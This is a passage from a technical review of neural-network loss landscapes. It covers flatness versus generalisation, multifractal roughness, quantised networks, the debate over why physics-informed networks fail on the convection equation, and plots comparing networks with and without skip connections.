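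Curvature clearly rises, but the evidence for smoothing is weaker. The 11 by 11 measurement grid is too coarse to detect fine ripples. SMAD can also fall just because a sample contains more minima, and the printed formula allows up to nine minima for the first score and up to 15 for the second. The contour plots for this copy look smoother at the later step, but they come from the same grid.

### Yang and colleagues' experiment

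The most detailed evidence that flatness alone is not enough comes from Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*. They trained thousands of networks, mainly versions of the image classifier ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied network width, which affects how easily the network can fit the data, and batch size, which affects how noisy training is. They averaged the results of five runs for each combination.

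They measured three things besides accuracy. For the shape around each solution, they used the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues. For connectivity, they searched for a low-loss curve between two separately trained networks, using the method of Garipov and colleagues, and calculated

mc = ½(L₁ + L₂) − L*

Here L₁ and L₂ are the training errors of the two networks, and L* is the error at the point on the curve where the error differs most from the average of L₁ and L₂. If both networks misclassify 1% of the training images and the curve reaches 11%, mc is −10, which indicates a barrier. If the curve stays at 1%, mc is zero and the networks are well connected. If both networks misclassify 40% but the curve dips to 25%, mc is 15. A positive value means that training failed to reach better networks, which lie on the curve between the two.

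The third measurement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares what the networks compute. It scores, from 0 to 1, how closely two networks match in which inputs they treat as similar. Networks that fit the training images perfectly would look alike on those images whatever they had learned, so Yang and colleagues compared their outputs on blends of training images instead.

The results fell into four groups, which they call phases.

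| Phase | Training loss | Curvature at the solutions | Between solutions | Where it tends to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | high | a barrier | narrow networks, small batches |
| II | high | high | lower error than at the ends | wide networks, small batches |
| III | near zero | low | a barrier | narrow networks, large batches |
| IV | near zero | low | about the same error as at the ends | wide networks, large batches |

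The change from high to low curvature coincides with a more than tenfold drop in training loss. Test accuracy improved clearly only when the networks were well connected. It was highest in what Yang and colleagues call Phase IV-B, where separately trained networks also gave similar outputs. In the rest of Phase IV, the solutions were flat and connected, but the networks' outputs differed more. The two parts have no sharp boundary.

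The paper describes Phase II inconsistently. The heading describes the phase as globally well-connected, but the text beneath it attributes poor mode connectivity to training's failure to find a reasonable minimum. The paper defines poor connectivity as a negative mc, while two networks that are not fully trained but are joined by a better path have a positive mc. The heading fits this definition, as long as "well-connected" is not taken to mean that the networks are good.

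### When the flatter network does worse

Phase III is important for understanding flatness because its networks reach almost zero training loss and have small Hessian eigenvalues, yet barriers separate them. In the basic experiment, they did worse on test images than the networks in Phase IV-A, the part of Phase IV where networks are less similar to each other, although the eigenvalues were almost the same.

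The contrast was stronger when Yang and colleagues replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. They fixed the network width at a value where large batches lead to Phase III. The best test accuracy came from smaller batches, in Phases I and II, where training had not converged and the solutions were sharper. Selecting for flatness or low training loss would therefore have picked a network with worse test accuracy.

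Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, because training with a low noise level throughout settles into whichever poor basin is nearby. They do not test a simpler explanation. A network with almost no training loss on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images has to memorise up to 5,000 wrong labels, while a network with higher training loss may have learned the common patterns without memorising the mistakes. In that case, the random labels would explain much of the difference in test accuracy, leaving less to be explained by the barriers between solutions.

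The result may not apply to ordinary training. Yang and colleagues obtained it with a constant learning rate, whereas most practical training lowers the rate over time. When they added learning-rate decay, the four phases remained and Phase IV-B was still the best, but they do not claim that the reversal in Phase III survives. Most of their networks were small image classifiers. The exception they describe, a six-layer transformer that translated German into English, had poorly connected solutions even at the largest size they tried. Training it to zero loss could give poor results on new text, which is consistent with translation systems benefiting from early stopping.

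### Bad data, small Hessian

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels. As it rose, the barriers between solutions grew and the networks' outputs became less alike, but the Hessian barely changed. With large batches, the Hessian became small whatever the share of wrong labels.

Cross-entropy becomes less curved as a network grows more confident, which probably explains much of this. If a network chooses between two classes and gives the training label a probability of p, the curvature of the loss with respect to its output score is p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the curvature falls from 0.09 to about 0.001, a factor of about 90, even if the label is wrong. For a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, a small Hessian is therefore partly a sign of confidence.

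Two other experiments also suggest that flatness alone is an ambiguous guide to generalisation. Wide networks trained with very little weight decay had extremely small Hessian traces, although weight decay usually improves performance on new data. With more training images, test accuracy and the similarity between networks rose, but the Hessian grew and connectivity got worse. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the three measurements as complementary. Widening networks mainly improves connectivity, while adding data mainly makes separately trained networks more similar.

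Networks can also reach the same training loss yet perform very differently on new data. *Double descent* (2025) studies networks that represent the state of a quantum system, and measures the ruggedness of the landscape by how much results vary between random starting weights. As the networks grew, the training loss varied less and less. Near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its training data, different starting weights led to the same training loss but very different test losses. The landscape there looked uniform on the training data but rugged on new data. With still larger networks, the test results became more alike again.

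### Landscapes that are rough at many scales

The ripples on the rippled slope all have the same width, but a real landscape could have smaller ripples on top of larger ones and be rougher in some places than in others. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Optimization on multifractal loss landscapes*, model the loss this way and argue that the roughness helps training.

The Hölder exponent H measures the roughness at each point and lies between 0 and 1 in this model. Within a small distance d of the point, the loss changes by up to about d^H, so a lower exponent means a rougher surface. If H is 0.3, moving 0.01 can change the loss by about 0.25, and moving 0.0001 can change it by about 0.06. If H is 0.7, the changes are about 0.04 and 0.0016. A landscape is multifractal if the exponent varies from place to place.

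Ly and Gong generated a random surface of this kind for two weights, with H between 0.3 and 0.7, on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points. They proved that the expected curvature is higher where the surface is rougher. If the constant in their formula is the same everywhere, the typical curvature on this grid is about 20 times as high at H = 0.3 as at H = 0.7. Flat minima in this model therefore tend to lie in smooth basins.

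The curvature also depends on the grid spacing. Halving the spacing raises the typical curvature by about 60% where H is 0.3 and by 23% where it is 0.7, because a finer grid includes smaller ripples. A single number can therefore describe how sharp such a surface is only if the scale is also given.

Next, they ran gradient descent from 100 random starting points with 40 step sizes. With very small steps, it stopped at a nearby minimum, as it does on the rippled slope. With very large steps, the loss fluctuated too much to be useful. Over a more than tenfold range of step sizes in between, the largest curvature hovered at or just above the stability limit, as it does in real networks. The weights wandered within a basin that contained many minima and never settled at one point.

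Roughness could help because the weights wander faster in rough basins. Ly and Gong's theory predicts that the average squared distance travelled at first grows in proportion to time in rough basins, but only as time to the power 2 − 2H in smooth basins, where H is above 0.5. Over a hundredfold increase in time, the squared distance grows a hundredfold in a rough basin but only about sixteenfold where H is 0.7. The weights therefore leave rough basins sooner and stay longer in smooth ones, where the flat minima are.

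This is consistent with the finding that ripples trap small steps. In Ly and Gong's model, training benefits from variation in roughness across the surface and from steps large enough to pass over the smallest ripples. When the roughness was the same everywhere, the wide range of useful step sizes disappeared.

To test the model on real networks, they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed its loss on two-dimensional slices at several stages of training. The slices had a wide range of Hölder exponents, and the network was in a basin that looked smoother than the higher-loss regions around it. The results were similar in eight set-ups with different networks, data and optimisers.

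Ly and Gong show that training moves towards smooth, flat regions. Their evidence that this improves performance on new data is indirect, because it relies on earlier studies that link flatness and connectivity to generalisation. Phase III in the study by Yang and colleagues is a reason not to infer generalisation from flatness alone. Ly and Gong's slices also run along random directions, which can hide important features, and use the loss on one fixed batch of images. They acknowledge that confirming the multifractal structure in more dimensions would need new methods.

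*Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) had already suggested that loss landscapes are fractal and that training moves from rougher to flatter regions. It estimated roughness from the points that training visited, so the result describes the landscape along one path. It also reports a fractal dimension of about 1.8 for a two-dimensional slice of a small classifier's landscape. A complete surface over two directions has a dimension of at least 2, so the 1.8 must describe something else, such as an outline in the plot, and is not comparable with Ly and Gong's exponents.

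### Low-precision networks

Many networks run with low-precision weights to save memory and energy. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, and a two-bit weight only four. Converting a network to such weights, which is called quantisation, creates a loss surface that is perfectly flat almost everywhere but still rough.

Suppose a weight w is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.5, and the loss is the squared distance between the rounded weight and 0.8. For any w between 0.25 and 0.75, the rounded value is 0.5 and the loss is 0.09. Just above 0.75, the rounded value jumps to 1 and the loss drops to 0.04. The loss surface is a staircase, and on every step the gradient and the Hessian are zero, whether the loss is high or low, so gradient descent doesn't move.

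The usual solution, quantisation-aware training, rounds the weights when computing the output but ignores the rounding when updating them. *LOTION* (2025) points out that this is not guaranteed to converge and proposes rounding at random instead. In the example, a weight of 0.6 would become 0.5 with 80% probability and 1 with 20% probability, so the average loss is 0.08. As w increases from 0.5 to 1, the average loss falls steadily from 0.09 to 0.04. Straight slopes replace the staircase, and the lowest points stay at the same allowed values. The slopes meet at corners, so the surface is continuous but not smooth.

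Rounding also shifts the weights by a known maximum amount, so a wide basin floor directly helps the network tolerate it. If the allowed values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, rounding shifts a weight by up to 0.07 at four bits and up to 0.33 at two bits. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes the landscape as a river of low loss in a nearly flat basin with steeper walls. At two bits, plain rounding pushes the network out of the basin, while quantisation-aware training follows a path with lower loss.

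A flat landscape around a quantised network is less informative. *QGen* (2024) compared quantised and full-precision versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The quantised versions had flatter plots but higher training loss, and the test loss was almost the same for all the networks. The paper takes this as a sign that the more precise networks overfit more, possibly because they end at sharper minima. The quantised networks had a smaller gap between training and test loss, but only because their training loss was higher. Rounding may also explain part of the flatness, because if the plot shifts the weights before rounding, a small shift leaves most of them at the same rounded value.

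Roughness can also depend on the type of network. *Jumping through Local Minima* (2023) slightly changed the spacing between allowed values in 4-bit networks and measured the test loss. For ResNet-18 the loss changed smoothly, while for DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, it was jagged, with many local peaks close to the lowest point. The transformer's many curved functions may be the cause, but this is only the paper's hypothesis. The experiment measured how sensitive the finished networks are to the spacing, not how the training loss varies with the weights, so it can't settle whether the transformer is harder to train.

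*Precision Highway for Ultra Low-Precision Quantization* (2018) added a route that carries information at higher precision through a ResNet-18 with two-bit weights and one-bit signals between layers. The loss surface became lower and smoother near the minimum, and the paper credits this shape with faster training and better accuracy. However, the extra route also lets the network pass on more information, which could improve accuracy even if the shape of the surface had no effect.

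Noise is often the main concern for networks in scientific instruments. Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*, examined a particle-physics network and a fusion network at several levels of precision and linked gently shaped landscapes to robustness against disturbances. They also treat low similarity between the outputs of separately trained copies as a sign of a rugged landscape. That inference is risky, because Yang and colleagues found networks with dissimilar outputs in landscapes that were flat and well connected.

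## The funnel-versus-bowl finding in physics-informed networks, and the dispute over it

The contrast between funnel-like and bowl-like profiles comes from physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, which solve differential equations. A PINN takes a position x and a time t and outputs a number u, such as the height of a wave. It trains without example solutions. Its loss measures how badly the output violates the equation at a set of positions and times called collocation points, and how much it differs from the known starting state and the conditions at the edges of the region. The derivatives in the equation are easy to obtain because software can differentiate the network's formula exactly.

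### The convection equation and its low-loss wrong answers

The convection equation describes a pattern that moves at a constant speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

In the standard test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, and the starting state is sin x. The two ends of the region must match, so a wave that leaves on the right re-enters on the left. The exact solution is sin(x − βt). At β = 1 the wave moves about a sixth of the way across the region, and at β = 50 it crosses almost eight times. The loss has three terms:

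loss = mean of (u(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × mean of (∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x)² + mean of (u(0, t) − u(2π, t))²

They penalise errors in the starting state, any mismatch between the two ends, and violations of the equation, which are weighted by λ.

The exact solution has zero loss for every β, but some very wrong outputs also have a loss close to zero. The table gives the loss of several outputs at β = 50 with λ = 1. The relative error is the root-mean-square difference between the output and the exact solution, divided by the root-mean-square size of the exact solution.

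| Output of the network | Loss | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Wave at 90% of the right speed | 12.5 | 154% |
| Zero everywhere | 0.5 | 100% |
| Right wave, but each part disappears when it reaches the right-hand end | 0.063 | 97% |
| Right wave, but it loses a fifth of its original height at each crossing | 0.013 | 77% |
| Right wave, but it loses a twentieth of its original height at each crossing | 0.0013 | 23% |
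| Exact solution | 0 | 0% |

The disappearing and shrinking waves satisfy the equation and the starting state, and break only the condition that the ends match. Once the speed β is above about 6.3, the loss of the disappearing wave is π/β, so this wrong answer has a lower loss at higher speeds. The loss of the shrinking waves falls steadily as the wave loses less height, so no barrier separates them from the exact solution. The slope is very gentle, though, and the error stays large until the loss is almost zero. This does not show whether a network's weights can follow the same route.

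### Rising error and a more complicated landscape

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks with four layers of 50 units on this problem. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps and rescales the next step to match. They tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged results over at least ten random starts. They describe the error as almost 100% for β above 10, although their detailed figures show a more gradual rise.

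| β | Error, ordinary training | Error, curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

They also plotted the loss around each trained network along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The surface was smooth at β = 1 and became more complicated and lopsided as β grew. They concluded that at high β the optimiser gets stuck in a local minimum with a very high loss. Reducing λ made the surface simpler, but the networks then violated the equation.

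The curriculum in the table first trains a network at a low β, then uses its weights to start training at a slightly higher β, and so on up to the target. The architecture is the same as before, so the network's size cannot explain why ordinary training fails. A second remedy, predicting one short time interval after another, cut errors from 51–96% to 1–3% on a related equation that combines a reaction with diffusion.

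Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the loss landscape was much smoother around networks trained with a curriculum than around those trained in the ordinary way. The curriculum ends with the same loss function as ordinary training, apart from the random choice of collocation points, so for a given β the rough and smooth plots show two places on essentially the same surface. The roughness was found where ordinary training stopped, and may not extend to the area around a good solution.

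### The funnel-like and bowl-like profiles

Geniesse and colleagues studied the same problem, sampling the loss landscape in three and four directions and training five networks with different random seeds for each setting. The error again rose with β, but more slowly at higher learning rates, and the lowest learning rate gave large errors even at low β. How quickly a PINN fails as β increases therefore depends partly on how it is trained.

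All five seeds gave funnel-like profiles at low β, where the error was low, and bowl-like profiles with more saddles at high β. Near the transition, the shape of the profile varied with the random seed.

Geniesse and colleagues think the profile around a good solution is narrow at the bottom because the equation allows few acceptable outputs, so a small shift in the weights soon violates it and the loss climbs quickly. They think the profile of a failed network is wide at the bottom because the network already violates the equation, so a shift does not immediately change its high loss.

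This is plausible, but uneven curvature can also give a perfectly smooth bowl a bowl-like profile, and a higher β probably makes the curvature more uneven. Listing the Hessian eigenvalues beside each profile would help distinguish the two explanations.

Other plots of the same problem are consistent about roughness but not about flatness. Xie and colleagues found that the number of saddles rose with β in two-dimensional samples. *LossLens* likewise shows many more branches in the merge tree at β = 50 than at β = 1, but it calls the landscape flat at β = 1 and sharp at β = 50, whereas Geniesse and colleagues call the high-β landscapes flatter. The increase in saddles is more dependable than any change in flatness.

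### Deep basins in image segmentation

Geniesse and colleagues also trained U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, on photographs of pets. They used seven learning rates and five random seeds, trained for 30 passes through the data, and sampled the loss along two directions. Early in training, the network was in a shallow basin where the loss was high everywhere. After five passes, the basin was much deeper, with high loss at its edges. It then flattened as training continued, so shifting the weights raised the loss less.

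The basins were deeper when the learning rate was too small or too large. Geniesse and colleagues take this as a sign that badly tuned networks are less stable.

For U-Net, a steep rise in loss around the network went with worse training, whereas for the PINNs it went with success. The results agree for networks that have learned little, since both an untrained U-Net and a failed PINN lie in fairly flat regions of high loss. Part of the difference in steepness around good networks may come from the measurements, because the U-Net samples used only two directions, scaled layer by layer. In any case, the depth or steepness of a basin does not indicate a good network across different tasks.

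### From the shape to the difficulty of training

Anyone who uses the PINN profiles to explain failed training infers that, because error rises and the landscape changes shape as β increases, the shape reveals or even causes the difficulty.

The rise in error is well established for ordinary training. The change in shape is also well established, but only near the point where training stopped. The conclusion is much weaker because β changes the loss function, the point where training stops, and the quality of the network there, and any of these could change the profile.

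The networks near the transition could help, because β is the same for all five seeds. Geniesse and colleagues suggest that the networks with funnel-like profiles found reasonable solutions while the others failed. However, they infer this success from the funnel-like shape, so it is not independent evidence that shape and success go together. Comparing each network's profile with its error would provide that evidence.

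Showing that the landscape causes the failure requires a different kind of experiment. It has to keep the loss surface the same and check whether an obstacle lies between the failed network and the solution.

### A barrier or a shared basin?

In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the precision of the arithmetic. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, while 64-bit numbers hold about 16. They compare two explanations of why physics-informed networks fail. Under the loss-barrier hypothesis, the failed network is in a different basin from the true solution, with a barrier between them. Under the same-basin hypothesis, both are in one basin with a wide, nearly flat floor, and training stops partway across.

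They trained networks with three layers of 512 units on a 101 by 101 grid of collocation points. In the table, the error is the average absolute difference from the true solution, divided by the solution's average size.

| Equation | Error in 32-bit | Error in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| Reaction | 0.98 | 0.027 |
| Wave | 0.27 | 0.008 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.97 | 0.016 |

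The best evidence for a shared basin comes from continuing a failed run. Xu and colleagues took a network for the convection equation that had stopped training in 32-bit arithmetic and continued training it in 64-bit for 2,000 more iterations. The loss fell a little further without rising first, and the error dropped steeply. If the network had been at a local minimum behind a high barrier, higher precision alone should not have let it escape. However, L-BFGS moves in finite steps, so it could in principle have jumped over a narrow ridge. Measuring the loss between steps would test this.

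The shrinking waves show why a small fall in the loss can bring a large fall in the error. The failed convection networks had an average loss of 0.013 and a root-mean-square relative error of 0.76. The wave that loses a fifth of its height at each crossing has almost exactly the same loss and error. The match may be partly luck, because it depends on how Xu and colleagues weighted the terms of the loss, but it shows that a network can have an error this large and still have a path to the solution along which the loss falls gently.

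Their other evidence is weaker. They trained networks from 2,000 random starts in 32-bit arithmetic and all failed, so the chance of success per start is probably below 0.15%. They argue that if the solution had a basin of its own, some starts should have landed in it. But a good basin can be very hard to find, as in the 38-atom cluster. Xu and colleagues also saw only one trough in a slice of the landscape, but a slice can easily miss a barrier.

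Network size also matters. The networks of Krishnapriyan and colleagues have four hidden layers of 50 units, or about 7,900 weights, while those of Xu and colleagues have about 527,000. Wider networks tend to have lower barriers. The convection equation is linear, so blending a failed output with the exact solution always lowers the loss. If the exact solution's share of the blend is s, the loss is (1 − s)² times the loss of the failed output. Any barrier must therefore come from limits on how the weights can change the output, and these limits are looser in wider networks.

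A network with enough spare units can avoid such a barrier. It can build the exact solution in units whose outgoing weights are zero, which leaves the loss unchanged, then gradually increase those weights while reducing the old units' outgoing weights to zero. A layer of 512 units has far more room for this than a layer of 50. Xu and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a barrier in a large network, but a small network could still have one.

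### Why training might stop early

Xu and colleagues blame the failures on L-BFGS's stopping rule. In the common software they used, the optimiser ends its inner loop when successive changes fall below a tolerance, which they give as 10⁻⁷. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a tiny but useful change can round to zero and the optimiser stops as if it had converged. In 64-bit arithmetic the gap near 1 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so much smaller changes survive rounding.

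They add that the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grows to around 10 during training, where the gaps between 32-bit numbers are wider. This step is less convincing, because if a norm of 10 is spread over 527,000 weights, a typical weight is about 0.014, and the gaps there are about 10⁻⁹, a hundredth of the tolerance.

Rounding could also distort the optimiser's curvature estimates. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) points out that methods like L-BFGS estimate curvature from the difference between successive gradients, which may require higher precision. Subtracting two nearly equal gradients cancels most of their digits and leaves a larger share of rounding error. In the paper's tests on the Poisson equation, 64-bit arithmetic cut the error about tenfold but took significantly more computing time.

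He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested whether tightening the tolerance also helps in 32-bit arithmetic. They set β = 50 and used a version of the optimiser that restarts its inner loop 1,000 times. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, the median error was about 1.0 in both precisions. At 10⁻⁹, it fell to 0.72 in 32-bit and 0.31 in 64-bit, and tightening to 10⁻¹¹ brought no further gain. Only one network in five reached an error below 0.05 at any setting. The tighter tolerance also raised the median running time in 64-bit arithmetic from about two minutes to 43 minutes. Precision and the stopping rule both matter, but improving both did not fix most of the networks in this set-up.

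### Replies to the precision result

He and Yuan also repeated the central comparison at β = 50, using five seeds and deciding beforehand what would count as success. They trained each network with Adam for 5,000 steps and then switched to L-BFGS.

| Seed | Error in 32-bit | Error in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.806 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.052 |

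They counted an error below 0.05 as success, so 64-bit arithmetic raised the number of successful runs only from zero to one. This understates the improvement, because the error fell more than tenfold for four of the five seeds. But the fifth seed's error stayed at 0.738, and the other four runs were less accurate than those of Xu and colleagues, whose 64-bit networks had an error of 0.007 by the same measure.

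Higher precision did not always help. On the wave equation, He and Yuan trained ten networks in each precision. Four succeeded in 32-bit and six in 64-bit, but three of the seeds that succeeded in 32-bit failed in 64-bit. They also tested a different kind of network, with an extra loss term that penalises disagreement between its predictions for overlapping time intervals. It solved the convection problem for two of five seeds in 32-bit, so training can succeed at low precision. But the extra term changes the loss surface, so this result does not show whether the original surface has a barrier.

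Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, reject both the loss-barrier and the same-basin hypothesis. They argue that failed networks do train successfully, but learn to satisfy the equation only at the collocation points and not between them. They measured the loss at 10,000 random points not used in training. In failed runs, this test loss stayed high while the training loss fell, and the violations of the equation dipped at exactly the collocation points.

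Andersen and Matsubara tested the idea by using fewer points. On the wave equation, 64-bit training succeeded with Xu and colleagues' grid of 10,201 points but failed with 144. It succeeded on the same 144 points after they added a penalty on how quickly the violation of the equation changes from place to place, which discourages the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points. On the convection equation at β = 50, either this penalty or an ordinary penalty on large weights allowed a 32-bit network to succeed with 400 points inside the region.

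This is strong evidence that overfitting causes some failures, especially on sparse grids. At β = 50, the wave at a fixed location oscillates once every 0.126 units of time. If the 400 points form a 20 by 20 grid, there are about 2.5 grid points in time per oscillation, compared with between 12 and 13 on the grid used by Xu and colleagues.

The evidence that overfitting explains every failure is less convincing. Andersen and Matsubara describe a failed convection run as close to a global minimum when its training loss was about 0.1. But a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 0.5 and the exact solution has a loss of zero, so the loss could still have fallen much further. The shrinking waves also have a low loss and a large error with any number of collocation points. Andersen and Matsubara attribute the failure on the Allen–Cahn equation to optimisation, since the training and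 test losses both stayed high in 32-bit arithmetic and 64-bit arithmetic fixed the problem.

### Uneven curvature

Poor conditioning is another possible explanation, and it requires no barrier. Near the exact solution, adding a stationary ripple of height 0.1 raises the loss by 12.5 at a wave speed of β = 50, because the ripple does not move with the wave. Making the whole wave 10% smaller raises the loss by only 0.005. The curvature is therefore about 2,500 times as high for the ripple as for the wave's height, compared with only twice as high at β = 1. These figures describe changes in the network's output, and the imbalance may be larger or smaller for changes in its weights. They still show how a higher wave speed can slow gradient descent without creating extra minima.

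*Challenges in Training PINNs* (Rathore, Lei and colleagues, 2024) measured the curvature of the loss in real networks. For the convection equation at β = 40, the Hessian had eigenvalues above 10,000 and many others near zero. The largest eigenvalues came mainly from the loss term for the differential equation. L-BFGS's rescaling reduced both the largest eigenvalue and the condition number by a factor of at least 1,000. The paper also proved that, under certain assumptions, the condition number grows faster than the square root of the number of collocation points.

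Running Adam first and then L-BFGS worked best. The best run at a speed of β = 40 had an error of 0.4%, with networks no wider than 400 units. Krishnapriyan and colleagues had an error of 96% at the same speed, so the difficulty depends heavily on the network and the training method.

Even the best runs stopped before reaching a minimum, with the gradient still clearly nonzero. L-BFGS chooses the length of each step by searching along its direction of travel, and sometimes the search failed to find an acceptable length although many existed. Rathore and colleagues then continued with a method closer to the full Newton method, which uses the Hessian more directly. On the convection equation, the loss fell by a factor of 16 and the error from 0.42% to 0.19%. Ordinary gradient descent from the same point made no progress.

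Rathore and colleagues continued training networks that had already nearly solved the equation. Xu and colleagues did the same with a network that had failed, and it succeeded with further training. Both experiments show that an optimiser can stop where the loss still slopes downward.

Rathore and colleagues also looked at networks with a low loss but a large error. These networks' outputs were close to zero almost everywhere. The outputs matched the starting state but not the conditions at the ends, much like the disappearing wave.

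### Different failures in different regimes

In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide a way to reconcile many of these results. They trained PINNs over a range of speeds and numbers of collocation points and found three regimes. With low speeds and enough points, training and test errors were both low. At high speeds, both could be high, which indicates an optimisation problem. With too few points, the training error was low but the test error was high, as in the overfitting that Andersen and Matsubara describe.

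The boundaries depended on the training method. With L-BFGS, training on the convection equation began to fail at a speed β of about 25. A method that enforces the equation as a strict constraint, instead of adding a fixed penalty, raised that limit to about 50. At β = 30, however, this method could need at least 5,000 collocation points, while curriculum training worked with 1,000.

Wang and colleagues' study bears directly on the profiles, and it shares an author, Michael Mahoney, with those of Krishnapriyan and of Geniesse. At low β, Wang and colleagues saw a deep, narrow valley surrounded by flat ground with high loss, where the gradient gives the optimiser little direction. In one series of runs at β = 5, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose sharply just as the loss fell fastest, which supports Geniesse and colleagues' view that a successful PINN has steep surroundings.

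They conclude that crossing barriers is not the main difficulty for PINNs. But elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the large Hessian eigenvalues as a sign that training often gets trapped in false minima. Large eigenvalues alone can't establish that, since they also occur in a smooth bowl with one minimum.

### Smooth landscapes on other equations

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard question whether PINN landscapes are especially rough. They trained small networks on a one-dimensional steady-state equation and on a problem about stretching an elastic material. On the one-dimensional problem, the loss on random planes through the trained networks was smooth and curved upwards around the solution. In 60 runs with different starting weights, the loss also fell steadily along the straight line from the starting weights to the solution.

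These results do not contradict the rough landscapes at high β, because they come from easier problems. The solution of the one-dimensional equation has only a few gentle bends, the networks trained successfully, and Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard built the boundary conditions into the network so that the loss needed no term for them. In the convection problem, the errors of the disappearing and shrinking waves fall in that term. Plotting the loss on random planes also tends to make the surface look more regular than it is.

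Most eigenvalues of their Hessians were close to zero, but the largest rose throughout training. Starting from a solution, they repeatedly moved the weights along the flattest direction until the weights had travelled about two and a half times the length of the original weight vector. The loss changed by less than 10⁻⁹. Shifting the weights of a successful PINN therefore raises the loss quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the profiles of Geniesse and colleagues emphasise the steep directions.

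Other equations do give rough plots. *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) shows a jagged slice around a standard PINN trained on an equation for the average time a randomly moving particle takes to escape a region. With noisy estimates of the solution added to the training, the slice was smooth and had a single minimum. The two slices come from different loss functions, so they show that changing the loss can change the landscape, but not that PINNs generally have rough landscapes.

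### What a profile drawn where training stopped can show

A profile drawn at the end of training can show whether the network is at a low point with steep sides or on flat ground with a high loss. Measuring the loss at new collocation points, which requires no known answers, is usually a way to find out with less computation whether a PINN has failed. One evaluation on 10,000 new points would reveal the overfitting that Andersen and Matsubara found, whereas a profile with three directions takes 68,921 evaluations. Low loss on new points doesn't guarantee a correct solution, since the shrinking waves also have low loss there, but a lower loss can still indicate a smaller error. For the convection equation, Rathore and colleagues found that a loss of 0.001 went with an error of about 10%, and a loss of 0.00001 with about 1%.

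A profile is a poor way to find out why training stopped. Xu and colleagues' failed network had a downhill route to the solution, but the loss fell only from about 0.013 to almost zero along it. Profiles follow the steepest directions, so they could easily miss such a gentle route. A wide bottom with many saddles is therefore compatible with a barrier, a stalled optimiser or overfitting.

A better test of the link between shape and difficulty would compare two profiles at β = 50, one around a network that failed in 32-bit arithmetic and one around the same network after 64-bit training had rescued it. Both would use the same loss function. If the rescued network had a funnel-like profile, the shape would reflect how well the network had solved the equation. If both profiles were bowl-like, the high speed itself would be the more likely cause. The smoother surroundings of the curriculum-trained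 networks favour the first outcome, but those plots covered only two directions.

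## Whether smoother landscapes make networks easier to train

Some network designs train much more easily than others, and the loss landscapes of these designs often look smoother when plotted. Many researchers have concluded that the smoothness explains the easy training. For this to be true, the surface has to be smoother along the path that training takes, which a plot of the loss around the finished network does not show. The smoothness also has to matter more than other things the design changes, such as the size of the gradients.

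### Skip connections and depth

The best-known plots behind this argument come from Li and colleagues, who compared networks with and without skip connections, each of which adds the input of a small group of layers to the group's output. They trained ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then removed the skip connections and trained the networks again from scratch. Every run made 300 passes through the data.

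| Layers | Skip connections | Starting step size | Training loss | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| 20 | no | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| 56 | yes | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.05% | 5.9% |
| 56 | no | 0.1 | 0.192 | 6.5% | 13.3% |
| 56 | no | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.7% | 10.8% |
| 110 | yes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| 110 | no | 0.01 | 0.258 | 8.7% | 16.4% |

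Without skip connections, the 110-layer network got 8.7% of its training images wrong, while the 20-layer network got 0.6% wrong. A deep network can copy a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so the 110-layer network could have done at least as well, but training failed to find weights that good.

Li and colleagues then plotted the loss on random planes through each trained network, using filter normalisation. Without skip connections, the 20-layer network had a nearly convex landscape. At 56 layers the landscape became "chaotic", with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the solution, and at 110 layers it was worse. With skip connections, the region of low loss was almost the same size and shape at 110 layers as at 20. Adding more filters to each layer also prevented the chaotic regions.

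The plots match the errors, but three things weaken the inference that smoother surfaces make training easier. First, the 56-layer network without skip connections ended with a training loss of 0.192 or 0.024, depending on the step size. Both runs had the same loss surface, so the surface alone does not determine how well training goes.

The 110-layer network also finished training with a loss more than a hundred times higher without skip connections than with them. That gap could explain part of the difference between the plots, as it could for the physics-informed networks. A fairer comparison would stop training the network with skip connections when its loss reached 0.258, the final loss of the network without them, and plot the landscape there.

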